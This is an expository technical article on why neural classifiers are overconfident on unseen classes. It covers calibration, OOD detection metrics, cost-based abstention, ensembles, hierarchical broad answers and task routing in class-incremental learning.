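# Overconfidence of neural classifiers on classes unseen in training, and what it costs in use

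## What a classifier's confidence means when the true class was never taught

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or sound recordings, into a fixed list of classes. It gives each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that most users read as the probability that the answer is right. An unseen class is one with no examples in the training data, and overconfidence on unseen classes means high confidence in one of the listed classes when the input belongs to none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the picture contains some feature that separates dogs from cats. A user who checks only low-confidence answers would miss this error.

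The difficulty would disappear if test inputs always came from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption, and several research fields have developed methods that do without it. In open-set recognition, a network trains on K of N classes and is then tested on all N. It has to label inputs from the K classes correctly and flag the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader because it covers any input from outside the training distribution, but unseen classes are its central case too.

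### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that with K classes and logits z₁ to z_K the probability of class k is

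p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives a picture a cat logit of 4 and a dog logit of 1. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, which makes 95% for cat and 5% for dog. If another picture gets −4 and −7, softmax returns 95% and 5% again, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. Any hint in the lower scores that the picture shows neither animal is lost. Softmax compares the known classes with each other and has no output for "none of these", so the highest probability can't fall below 50% with two classes, or below 1/K with K classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) stress, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, that high probabilities arise easily because the exponential grows so fast. With two classes, a gap of 3 between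 the logits already gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%.

Training determines the logits by adjusting the network's weights, usually to reduce the cross-entropy. This is the average of −log(p) over the labelled examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the first picture above really shows a cat, its −log(p) is about 0.05; if it shows a dog, about 3.05. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall the standard result that the expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match P(y|x), the true chance of label y given input x. They also point out that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then keep lowering the cross-entropy by widening the gaps between logits, so training continues to raise its confidence.

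The standard result holds only for inputs that occur in the training distribution. The expected loss weights each input x by P(x), how often x turns up in that distribution. Where P(x) is zero, the network can output 50/50 or 99/1 without changing the expected loss. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, describe P(y|x) in such regions as "unregulated and unstable". The network's output there is a by-product of parameters fitted to other inputs. The aeroplane is a worse case, because no split of the probability between cat and dog would be correct.

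This argument shows that nothing in the loss prevents high confidence on an aeroplane, but not that high confidence must follow. A network could just as well assign 50% to each class. Researchers disagree about why so many networks are highly confident instead. Some blame the form of the function the network computes. For networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, confidence provably approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction. Others point to the lack of negative examples in training, to mismatched score scales, or to the features the network has learned.

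### Calibration, temperature and detection

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The error was 16.5% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

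Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on labelled examples held back from training. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. On the CIFAR-100 network, the method cut the calibration error to 1.3%. It cannot change the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

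All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state openly, that the examples used for training, for choosing T and for testing come from the same distribution. Calibration describes a classifier's behaviour only on that distribution. On inputs from unseen classes, every label the network can give is wrong, so its accuracy is zero, but its confidence is still at least 1/K. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on the classes it was trained on and badly overconfident on everything else.

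Unlike calibration, detection only requires that known-class inputs score higher than unseen-class ones. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the score and flags any input below a threshold. The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random known-class input scores above a random unseen-class input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such detectors, defines a second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, as the share of unseen-class inputs that still pass when the threshold lets 95% of known-class inputs through.

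Suppose a classifier assigns confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to four known-class inputs, and 0.97, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50 to four inputs from an unseen class. The known-class input scores higher in twelve of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Keeping at least 95% of only four known-class inputs means keeping all four, which puts the threshold at 0.80. Two of the four unseen-class inputs also pass, so the false positive rate is 50% despite the respectable AUROC.

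Since AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank, it can also be high when every score is misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Four different troubles often go under the one name of overconfidence, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the next.

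The most common error is on a known class, such as when the network labels a cat as a dog. The correct answer is on the network's list of classes, and low confidence is appropriate when the picture is ambiguous. Li and colleagues distinguish this label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class fits, from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A blurred photograph of a cat can have high label uncertainty but leave little doubt that it belongs to the distribution, and the reverse is true of an aeroplane that happens to trigger dog-like features.

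Inputs from unseen but related classes are harder to catch. Semantic shift means that new classes appear, while covariate shift means that known classes look different, for instance in different lighting or as drawings. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection for images, calls data near-OOD if it has only a semantic shift, so the classes are new but the pictures otherwise resemble the training set. In an early test of this sort on text, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave it posts on the other five. The AUROC was 75%. The classifier's average confidence was 65% on the unseen subjects and 53% on the posts from its own subjects that it got wrong, so a user who relied on confidence would have had more warning of ordinary mistakes than of unseen subjects.

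Far-OOD inputs differ from the training data in both class and general appearance, like the noise in the digit experiment or street scenes given to an animal classifier. They are usually easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. The argument from P(x) = 0 also applies most clearly to them, because a near-OOD picture may be very close to training examples of a known class.

Adversarial inputs are a separate matter because someone has searched for them. An attacker uses the network's own responses to alter an input, often invisibly, until the output changes, and the true class is often one the network was taught. Vasconcelos's doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (1995), describes a forerunner of this technique. Vasconcelos froze the weights of a trained digit reader and changed random dot patterns step by step until the network accepted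 each as a chosen digit. The results were so deformed that few people would have recognised them as digits. Such a search finds the worst inputs that exist, but it does not measure how often a camera or a user would produce one.

### Classes learned in stages

So far, "unseen" has meant unseen by the whole system, but in class-incremental learning the term becomes relative. The system learns its classes in successive groups, called tasks, and must then classify inputs among all the classes without being told which task each input comes from. According to *A wholistic view of continual learning with deep neural networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2023), benchmarks for this setting mostly split the classes of a standard image collection into disjoint sets and present the sets one after another.

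*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes task-incremental learning, in which the system is told which task each test input belongs to, from class-incremental learning, in which it has to infer the task as well as solve it. (In a third scenario, domain-incremental learning, the system isn't told the task but doesn't need to identify it.) If handwritten digits are split into five tasks of two digits each, a task-incremental system might choose between 0 and 1, knowing that the answer is one of them, while a class-incremental system has to choose among all ten digits.

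A common design gives each task its own output layer, or head, which scores only that task's classes. When the task is given, the system uses the matching head and ignores the others. When it isn't, the system must choose a head, either explicitly or by comparing the heads' scores, which is called task routing. For a head trained only on the digits 0 and 1, a handwritten 7 belongs to an unseen class and is near-OOD, even though the system learned to recognize 7s well in a different task. If that head has its own softmax, the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1 must still add up to 100%. Research on continual learning has concentrated on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before, but a system that forgot nothing would still have the routing problem.

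### Early warnings and a demonstration from 2018

Researchers noticed this problem well before the deep learning era. Mundt and colleagues trace the observation to a 1990 paper by Matan and others, and Vasconcelos credits Linden and Kindermann with one of the first detailed studies, in 1989. Vasconcelos also retells Smieja and Mühlenbein's "dog-paw test", a thought experiment about what a digit reader will report if someone leaves its drawing board unattended and a dog puts its paw on it. In 1994, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which used the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as its test case, named novel inputs as an important potential source of error in networks already in routine use.

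Vasconcelos tested a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits by giving it 7,800 handwritten letters. The network was set to reject any input whose highest output did not exceed the others by a set margin. At a margin of 0.15, it rejected 17% of the letters. Raising the margin to 0.65 increased this to 64%, but correct recognition of real digits fell to 73%, from 92% with no margin. The test was severe because some of the accepted letters, such as a handwritten O, can't be told from digits without context. Vasconcelos attributes the other acceptances to training, which places boundaries between the classes but not around them, so each class's region extends to the edge of the input space.

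The network in that experiment had no softmax. Each of its ten output units computed its own value, so all ten could have stayed low for a letter. Yet one still stood out for most letters at the smaller margin, so the rule that probabilities must sum to one cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence.

Li and Hoiem studied this question in modern image networks in 2018, using test data similar to the training data. They trained one network to tell cats from dogs using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. The error rate rose from 1.6% on familiar breeds to 9.5% on new ones, and the calibration error from 1.0% to 7.8%. A second network sorted animals into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians, with half the ImageNet categories in each group left out of training. Its error rate rose from 10.4% to 29.1%, and its calibration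 error from 4.8% to 18.7%. A third network classified faces by gender after training on people aged 18 to 59. Its 99%-confident answers were twelve times as likely to be wrong for faces outside that age range.

These held-out breeds and species still had a correct label on the list, because an unfamiliar breed of dog is a dog, so the experiments do not directly test "none of these". They show that confidence falls less than accuracy as inputs become less familiar, even when the change is as mild as a new breed. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar breeds, reduced the calibration error on those breeds from 1.0% to 0.4%, but on new breeds only from 7.8% to 6.0%. Averaging ten calibrated networks reduced the error on new breeds further, to 4.2%. Li and Hoiem found that the temperature that suited the familiar animals was too low for the unfamiliar ones, and the right increase could not be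 determined without examples of the unfamiliar ones.

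## What overconfidence on unseen classes costs the user

The harm from an overconfident answer depends on how the user acts on it. It is small if a person checks every label, but can be large if an automatic system acts on every label whose confidence is above a threshold. Assigning a value to each outcome makes the harm measurable. The classifier's utility is then the expected value of the user's decisions. For each input, the user can act on the classifier's answer or abstain, leaving the input to a person or another method.

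### The confidence at which answering pays

Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost 4, and let abstaining be worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

If a right answer gains the user g, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining gains nothing, the user should act only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (g + c), and otherwise abstain. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, this threshold is 80%. With a loss of 9, it is 90%. Statisticians call this policy Chow's rule. It requires the true chance of being right, but the user has only the classifier's confidence. Calibration can bring the two close together on known classes, but on unseen classes the true chance is zero, whatever the confidence.

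Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 800 from known classes and 200 from unseen ones. All 800 known-class inputs pass the 80% threshold, and the classifier labels 95% of them correctly. That makes 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with a net value of 760 − (4 × 40) = 600. Each unseen-class input that passes the threshold reduces the net value by 4.

| Unseen-class inputs that pass | Wrong answers they add | Net value | Accuracy of all answers acted on |
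|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 95% |
| 10% | 20 | 520 | 93% |
| 60% | 120 | 120 | 83% |
| 75% | 150 | 0 | 80% |
| 100% | 200 | −200 | 76% |

At 75%, the harm from errors on unseen classes equals the benefit from known classes, so the user would do as well without the classifier. Accuracy on known classes is 95% in every row.

The result also depends on how common unseen classes are. If 60% of inputs from unseen classes pass, the net value reaches zero when these classes make up about 24% of all inputs, compared with 65% if only 10% pass. The user can usually estimate the costs of errors but seldom knows the share of inputs from unseen classes in advance, and it may change from month to month.

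A stricter threshold helps if it rejects enough unseen-class inputs for each known-class input it also rejects. In this example, the user gains 0.75 on average from accepting a known-class input and loses 4 from accepting an unseen-class one, so the user still benefits from rejecting up to five known-class inputs to catch one from an unseen class. Whether a threshold can achieve that ratio depends on how the two groups' confidences overlap.

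### Why a fixed confidence threshold falls short

Research on when a classifier should abstain is called selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to give it. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers. Lowering coverage usually lowers the risk. Under this definition, all inputs come from a single distribution, so it does not cover unseen classes.

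*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) includes inputs from unseen classes in the loss. The loss is 0 for an accepted right answer, β for an accepted wrong answer on a known class, and 1 − β for any accepted input from an unseen class. The user picks β between 0 and 1, and setting it to one half treats both errors alike, as in the example above. Under this loss, rejecting a known-class input does no harm if the classifier would have mislabelled it. The user therefore wants to separate right answers from both wrong answers and unseen-class inputs, while standard out-of-distribution detection only separates known classes from unseen ones.

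When unseen classes turn up in use, even a perfectly trained classifier's confidence is not the best way to separate answers worth acting on from the rest. Suppose a classifier has learned only cats and dogs, but foxes also turn up. For one blurred picture, the true chances are 19% cat, 1% dog and 80% fox. The classifier has learned the chances given that the animal is a cat or a dog, so it reports 0.19 / 0.20 = 95% for cat. A second picture has an 88% chance of showing a cat, 12% a dog and no chance of a fox, so the classifier reports 88% for cat. If acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 4, acting on the first answer is worth 5 × 0.19 − 4 = −3.05 on average, and acting on the second is worth 0.40. But any confidence threshold that accepts the second answer also accepts the first.

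If an input has probability u of coming from an unseen class, the true chance of a right answer is the classifier's confidence times (1 − u). At the costs above, answering is worthwhile only when the confidence exceeds 0.8 / (1 − u), so the threshold has to change with each input's u. The threshold is 89% when u is 10%, and no confidence is high enough when u is 20% or more.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the general rule. It takes a weighted sum of the chance of error if the input belongs to a known class and the ratio of how often such an input occurs outside the training distribution to how often it occurs inside. It rejects the input when this sum exceeds the penalty for rejecting. Chow's rule is the special case in which errors on unseen classes carry no penalty. They also prove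 that, for some class probabilities, no fixed threshold on confidence matches the best rule. In their example, all known classes are equally likely for every input, so confidence is always the same and carries no information about the unseen class.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a rule of the same form when the user requires that a minimum share of known-class inputs get an answer. They prove that no algorithm can learn this rule from known-class examples alone if the known and unseen distributions are unrestricted. This is a worst-case result, so a method may still do well where unseen classes look different from known ones, but its success then depends on that assumption. Their method learns the ratio from an unlabelled sample of the inputs that arrive in use. Training on collected outliers is another way to supply information about unseen classes.

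Rejecting an input can also be an error, for example when a door lock doesn't open for a resident. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish false acceptance of an unknown person or class, false rejection of a known one, and misidentification of one known class as another. An accepted input can be a false acceptance or a misidentification, while a rejected one can only be a false rejection. Their score, MPRisk, is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the errors possible after a given decision, plus a penalty for rejections that may be due to a poor-quality input. The weights can represent how serious each error is relative to the others.

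MPRisk was compared with an existing score based on how far an input moves the system's probabilities from their starting values. Evidence split evenly between two known people moves the probabilities a long way but leaves an even chance of error. On a set of questions sorted by topic, the raw measure of this movement ranked a wrong decision as safer than a right one in 81% of pairs. Across nine image, audio and text benchmarks, MPRisk ranked decisions best or joint best at every setting tested on images and audio, and at most settings on text.

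### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy on known classes cannot measure these losses because its test set contains no unseen classes. AUROC does use unseen-class inputs, but it summarises a detector over all possible thresholds, while a user works at one threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares AUROC with the aim of a cost-based detector, which minimises a weighted sum of the share of known-class inputs it flags and the share of unseen-class inputs it misses. The weights reflect how harmful each error is, and AUROC does not include them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same objection for medicine, where the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

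Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 100 bird species from the CUB collection, using features from a large pre-trained image network, and tested it on 100 other species. Plain confidence separated seen from unseen species with an AUROC of 85%. Yet at its default threshold, which was above 90%, the system accepted 44% of the unseen-species pictures that had a confidence of at least 90%. On a harder set drawn from ImageNet, the AUROC was again 85%, and the system accepted 76% of the unseen-class pictures with that level of confidence.

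Chen and colleagues also report how many known-class and unseen-class pictures each of several detectors accepted at its default threshold. Applying the costs above to their rates, with 800 known-class and 200 unseen-class inputs, gives these net values for the birds:

| Score used to accept or reject | AUROC | Known-class inputs answered correctly | Unseen-class inputs accepted | Net value per 1,000 inputs |
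|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.2% | 75.4% | 16.3% | 447 |
| Energy | 83.1% | 83.5% | 31.8% | 350 |
| ViM | 82.6% | 59.9% | 13.8% | 337 |
| CADRef | 82.2% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 190 |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. ViM and CADRef are detectors that also use the network's internal features. CADRef answered the most known-class pictures correctly but was worth the least, at 190. ViM was worth 337, although the two differ by less than half a point in AUROC. Much of the gap in worth comes from the default thresholds, which a user could move, but the user can't tell from AUROC where to move them.

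Chen and colleagues propose accepting an answer only if the input is close enough to training examples of the predicted class and fits the known data as a whole. They set every method to reject 41% of bird pictures from known classes. Among pictures of unseen species with at least 90% confidence, the new method accepted 20%, while plain confidence accepted 26%. Over all pictures of unseen species, however, the new method accepted slightly more, 11.6% against 9.7%. At the costs above, it would be worth 342, compared with 382 for plain confidence. The new method is worth using only if errors made with high confidence cost more than other errors. Chen and colleagues argue that they do, because many screening systems send only low-confidence answers to a person for review.

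A detector with a better AUROC can still lead to worse decisions. Xia and Bouganis trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and compared confidence with energy, using photographs of plants as unseen classes. Energy was the better detector by the usual measure, which counts every known-class picture as one to accept. When only correctly labelled pictures counted, the two were nearly equal, with an AUROC of 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for confidence. Energy's earlier advantage came from giving higher scores to pictures the network mislabelled. It was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on known classes, with an AUROC of 82% against 90% for confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also points out that the usual test rewards a score for failing to flag mistakes on known classes.

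Xia and Bouganis propose keeping confidence as the main score and adding a second, feature-based score that has more influence the lower it is, so that it mainly affects inputs that look unusual. Across nine sets of out-of-distribution images, the best version averaged an AUROC of 93.4%, compared with 91.0% for confidence alone, and was almost as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gain is modest, but the energy score gained less, averaging 92.1%, and lost eight points on the second task.

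Even methods designed to abstain do not always abstain on inputs unlike their training data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 such methods on out-of-distribution images, all of which they should have rejected. In the tests with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all the images at the five strictest settings. In the tests with TissueMNIST, a collection of small microscope images, most methods accepted nearly all the images at every setting, and only an ensemble and one other method rejected them.

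Text classifiers have the same problem. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and GPT-2, two small, old language models, to sort scientific abstracts into 132 subject categories. The test set also contained abstracts from 44 other categories. They chose the rejection threshold on validation data that included unknown categories, which is more help than most users would have, and measured the accuracy of labelling and rejection together. Plain confidence gave the best result, 32%. The largest logit did about as well, and so did COSTARR, a computer vision method that combines features from before and after the last layer's weighting. Energy reached only 17%.

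In a preliminary test with eight categories, BERT reached 75%. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result on the full task to weak models and the similarity between neighbouring fields such as statistics and mathematics. Ordinary mislabelling therefore accounts for an unknown part of the 68% of papers handled wrongly. With plain confidence as the score, results also dropped sharply once the threshold rose above 20%. Their measure penalises abstaining on a known-class paper as much as mislabelling it, which favours low thresholds. A user for whom a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good would need a much higher threshold, and would get few answers.

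### Merging classifiers that learned different classes

Some systems combine separately trained classifiers, so each classifier constantly receives inputs from the others' classes. The system compares their confidences directly, so an overconfident answer from one classifier can displace a right answer from another. Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, turned this into a test called separable concept learning. They divide the classes into groups of two or more and train one classifier on each group. They then combine the classifiers' probabilities, rescale them to sum to one, and predict the class with the highest value. The score is accuracy over all classes. The test needs no threshold and no extra collection of outliers, since each group supplies unseen classes for the others. Class-incremental accuracy measures something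 similar when the groups arrive one after another.

Suppose one classifier is trained on cats and dogs, another is trained on ships and lorries, and a merged system picks the class with the highest score from either. Given a picture of a cat, the first classifier gives 90% to cat. If the second gives 95% to ship, the merged system outputs "ship", even though the first classifier was right. Rescaling the combined scores does not help because it divides them all by the same number, so ship still ranks highest.

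This also explains why merged accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the separate classifiers, each tested on its own classes. The merged system is right only when the true class has the highest value in the whole list. That class then also has the highest value within its own group, so the group's classifier is right on its own too. The gap between the two accuracies is the share of inputs that the right group's classifier labels correctly but the merged system gets wrong because a classifier that never learned the true class gives one of its own classes a higher value.

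Kardan and colleagues ran this test with ordinary ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) had made such ensembles a standard remedy for overconfidence. Its ensembles consist of the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. If three networks are shown a letter and each gives 95% to a different digit, their average confidence is only about a third, but if all three give 95% to the same digit, the average is still 95%.

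Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of digit classifiers on letters, house-number classifiers on pictures of objects, and dog-breed classifiers on pictures of other things. Larger ensembles spread their probability more widely on these unseen classes. On a mixture of digits and letters, the ensemble's answers above a given confidence were right more often than those from Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated runs of one network with random units switched off. Among the letters, the networks still agreed most strongly on I, which looks like a 1. Kardan and colleagues later found that even an ensemble of 50 digit classifiers gave more than 95% confidence to about 34% of letters.

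In the merged test, Kardan and colleagues split each collection's classes into two halves and used an ensemble of three networks for each half. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, merged accuracy was 82.4%. Ensembles trained on all ten classes reached about 93%, but they used five networks instead of three, so the difference of nearly eleven points is not due purely to merging. The difference also understates the conflict between the halves if choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten, as one would expect. On CIFAR-100, merged accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 69.2% for training on all classes. For a user who acts on every answer at the costs above, a fall in accuracy from 93.1% to 82.4% lowers the net value of 1,000 answers from 655 to 120.

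One proposed remedy, the fitted ensemble, relies on the rule that an input can't be more likely to show a cat than to show a cat or a dog. Besides the usual classifier, it trains others on superclasses, which group the original classes in different ways. With four classes A, B, C and D, one network might learn to distinguish {A, D} from {B, C}, and another {A, B} from {C, D}. The system then caps each class's probability at the lowest probability any network assigns to a group containing that class. If the usual classifier assigns 90% to A, but the other two assign 30% to {A, D} and 80% to {A, B}, A ends up with 30%.

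The groups do not have to be meaningful, because their purpose is to make the networks disagree about inputs none of them has learned. After the capping, the values no longer have to sum to one, so they can all be low when an input belongs to none of the classes. In the test with letters, the share of inputs that received more than 95% confidence fell from about 34% to 15.5%.

Fitted ensembles improved accuracy only slightly on the merged tests, leaving most of the loss from merging in place. They reached 83.5% on CIFAR-10, one point above ordinary ensembles, and 62.8% on CIFAR-100, two points above. The CIFAR-10 result is an average of five runs, while the CIFAR-100 result is from a single run. Each fitted ensemble contained four networks, so the tests compared twelve networks with three for each half, and the extra networks may explain part of the gain.

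Taking the lowest of several probabilities also lowers confidence in right answers. On ImageNet, a fitted ensemble and an ordinary one had nearly the same accuracy, about 76%. The fitted ensemble's average confidence was 30% when it was wrong, against 53% for the ordinary ensemble, and 75% when it was right, against 86%. A user who keeps the 80% threshold would therefore reject more right answers. Lowering the threshold could recover many of them, because the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers grew from 33 to 45 points. But the user would have to choose the new threshold by trial on held-out data, because the capped values no longer match the chance of being right.

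### A broader answer instead of none

A classifier that is unsure of a ship's exact type could give a broader answer, such as "cargo ship", instead of abstaining. Suppose a correct exact answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and abstaining scores 0. An exact answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of 5p − 4, which is better than abstaining when p is above 80%. If the broad answer is certain to be right and scores 0.5, the exact answer is the better choice only when p is above 90%.

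Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, study how to train a classifier to give broad answers when some types never receive labels of their own. Their example merges two collections of ship photographs. One labels container ships by type, while the other labels everything "cargo ship", including bulk carriers, so no picture is labeled "bulk carrier". Standard training scores the label "cargo ship" by the total probability of all types under it, so a picture of a bulk carrier gives no reason to prefer one type over another. Because container ships have exact labels elsewhere in the data, that type ends up with the probability, and the classifier labels a bulk carrier as a container ship.

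Arbor gives each affected group an extra class, such as "cargo ship, type unknown". A separate unit, the gate, sets the fraction of the group's probability that goes to this class, and the named types share the rest. To train the gate, Arbor needs an estimate of how often ships of the named types carry only a broad label. Without this estimate, Arbor would treat every broad label as a sign of an unnamed type. Arbor outputs either the exact type or the broad group, depending on the probabilities and a threshold chosen with validation data.

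Mohammad and Younis compared Arbor with seven existing classifiers that use the same hierarchy. One class in each group never had an exact label, and 90% of the other training images had only a broad one. Each figure for the existing classifiers is the best that any of the seven achieved on that line:

| | Cars | Birds | Aircraft | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed types given the right broad answer, Arbor | 85% | 76% | 83% | 80% |
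| The same, best existing classifier | 14% | 17% | 17% | 81% |
| Named types given the exact answer, Arbor | 61% | 58% | 62% | 68% |
| The same, best existing classifier | 77% | 63% | 73% | 78% |
| Wrong answers over all images, Arbor | 11% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| The same, best existing classifier | 22% | 23% | 23% | 6% |

Arbor finds most of the unnamed types but gives 5 to 16 points fewer exact answers on the named ones, because it often gives the broader answer "cargo ship" even for a container ship, which is a named type. It can still distinguish the named types, since its accuracy on cars, birds and aircraft is within 1.6 points of the best existing classifier's when it has to name a type every time.

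Whether it is worth giving up exact answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much each matters. On cars, Arbor gives at least 11 fewer wrong answers per 100 images and at most 16 fewer exact ones. If a wrong answer loses 4 points and an exact answer earns 1, Arbor saves at least 44 points and gives up at most 16, so it comes out ahead even if broad answers earn nothing. On CIFAR-100, the best existing classifiers gave more exact answers and fewer wrong ones than Arbor. One of them also found slightly more of the unnamed types, though its share fell from 81% to 51% when Mohammad and Younis chose the unnamed types at random.

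Pictures of these unnamed types appear in training under a broad label, so the types are not strictly unseen classes. Arbor also needs a hierarchy that lists them. If a class is missing from both the training pictures and the hierarchy, Arbor still assigns its pictures to one of the known types.

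## How overconfidence distorts predictions when classes are learned in stages

Systems that learn their classes in stages face the same conflict as merged classifiers. If each task has its own head, every input is foreign to all the heads but one, meaning that its class belongs to a different task from theirs.

Suppose head A has learned cats and dogs, and head B has learned cars and trucks. A photo of a cat produces these scores:

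| | Cat (A) | Dog (A) | Car (B) | Truck (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Probability within the head | 95% | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| Probability over all four classes | 12% | 1% | 87% | 1% |

Both heads are confident, and head A is right. But the highest logit is 6, so the combined system predicts "car", whether or not it applies a single softmax over all four logits.

Suppose that for a photo of a car, head A's highest logit is 5 and head B's is 6.5. Head A is overconfident, since it scores the car higher than it scored the real cat. The system still answers "car" because head B's score is higher. An overconfident head causes an error only when it outscores the head that learned the class.

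The heads' scores also have to be comparable with each other, even if each head scores its own classes above foreign ones. Suppose head A's highest logit for the car were 3 instead of 5. Head A would then score the cat (4) above the car (3), and head B would score the car (6.5) above the cat (6). Both would be perfect detectors on these two photos, with an AUROC of 100%. The system would still call the cat a car, because head B's score for the cat (6) is higher than head A's (4).

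### Within-task prediction and task prediction

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate the two things such a system has to get right. An input that belongs to class j of task k also belongs to task k. If the tasks share no classes, it belongs to no other task, so the other tasks contribute nothing to its probability, and

P(class j of task k) = P(class j, given task k) × P(task k).

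P(class j, given task k) is within-task prediction, the only factor needed when the user supplies the task. P(task k) is task prediction, a probabilistic form of task routing. In the cat photo, cat has 95.3% of head A's probability and head A has 12.4% of the total, so cat's overall probability is the product of the two, the 12% in the table.

Taking −log turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss is the within-task prediction loss plus the task prediction loss. For the cat photo, these are 0.05 and 2.09, for a total of 2.14, so almost all of the loss comes from choosing between the heads. Therefore, if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss is at most δ, the total is at most ε + δ.

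Kim and colleagues then connect task prediction with OOD detection. Give each task a detector that outputs the probability that an input belongs to that task, and measure its loss by cross-entropy too. If the task loss is at most δ, the task probabilities themselves can serve as detectors, each with a loss of at most δ. The reverse also works. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives task probabilities. If the detector for task k has a loss of at most δ_k, and the within-task loss is at most ε, the total loss is at most

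ε + (Σ 1[x in task k] · e^(δ_k)) × (Σ (1 − e^(−δ_k))),

where both sums run over all tasks. The term 1[x in task k] is 1 for the input's own task and 0 for the others. When all T detectors have the same limit δ, the bound becomes ε + T(e^δ − 1).

With 10 tasks and a detector loss of δ = 0.1, this bound is about 1.05 above ε. With 100 tasks and δ = 0.01, it is about 1.0 above ε. Ten times as many tasks thus require about a tenth of the detector loss for the same guarantee, because small errors add up across detectors. In the 10-task case, the right detector may output as little as 90%, while each of the nine others outputs nearly 10%. Those nine outputs sum to 86%, so after dividing by the total of all ten outputs, the true task gets only 51%.

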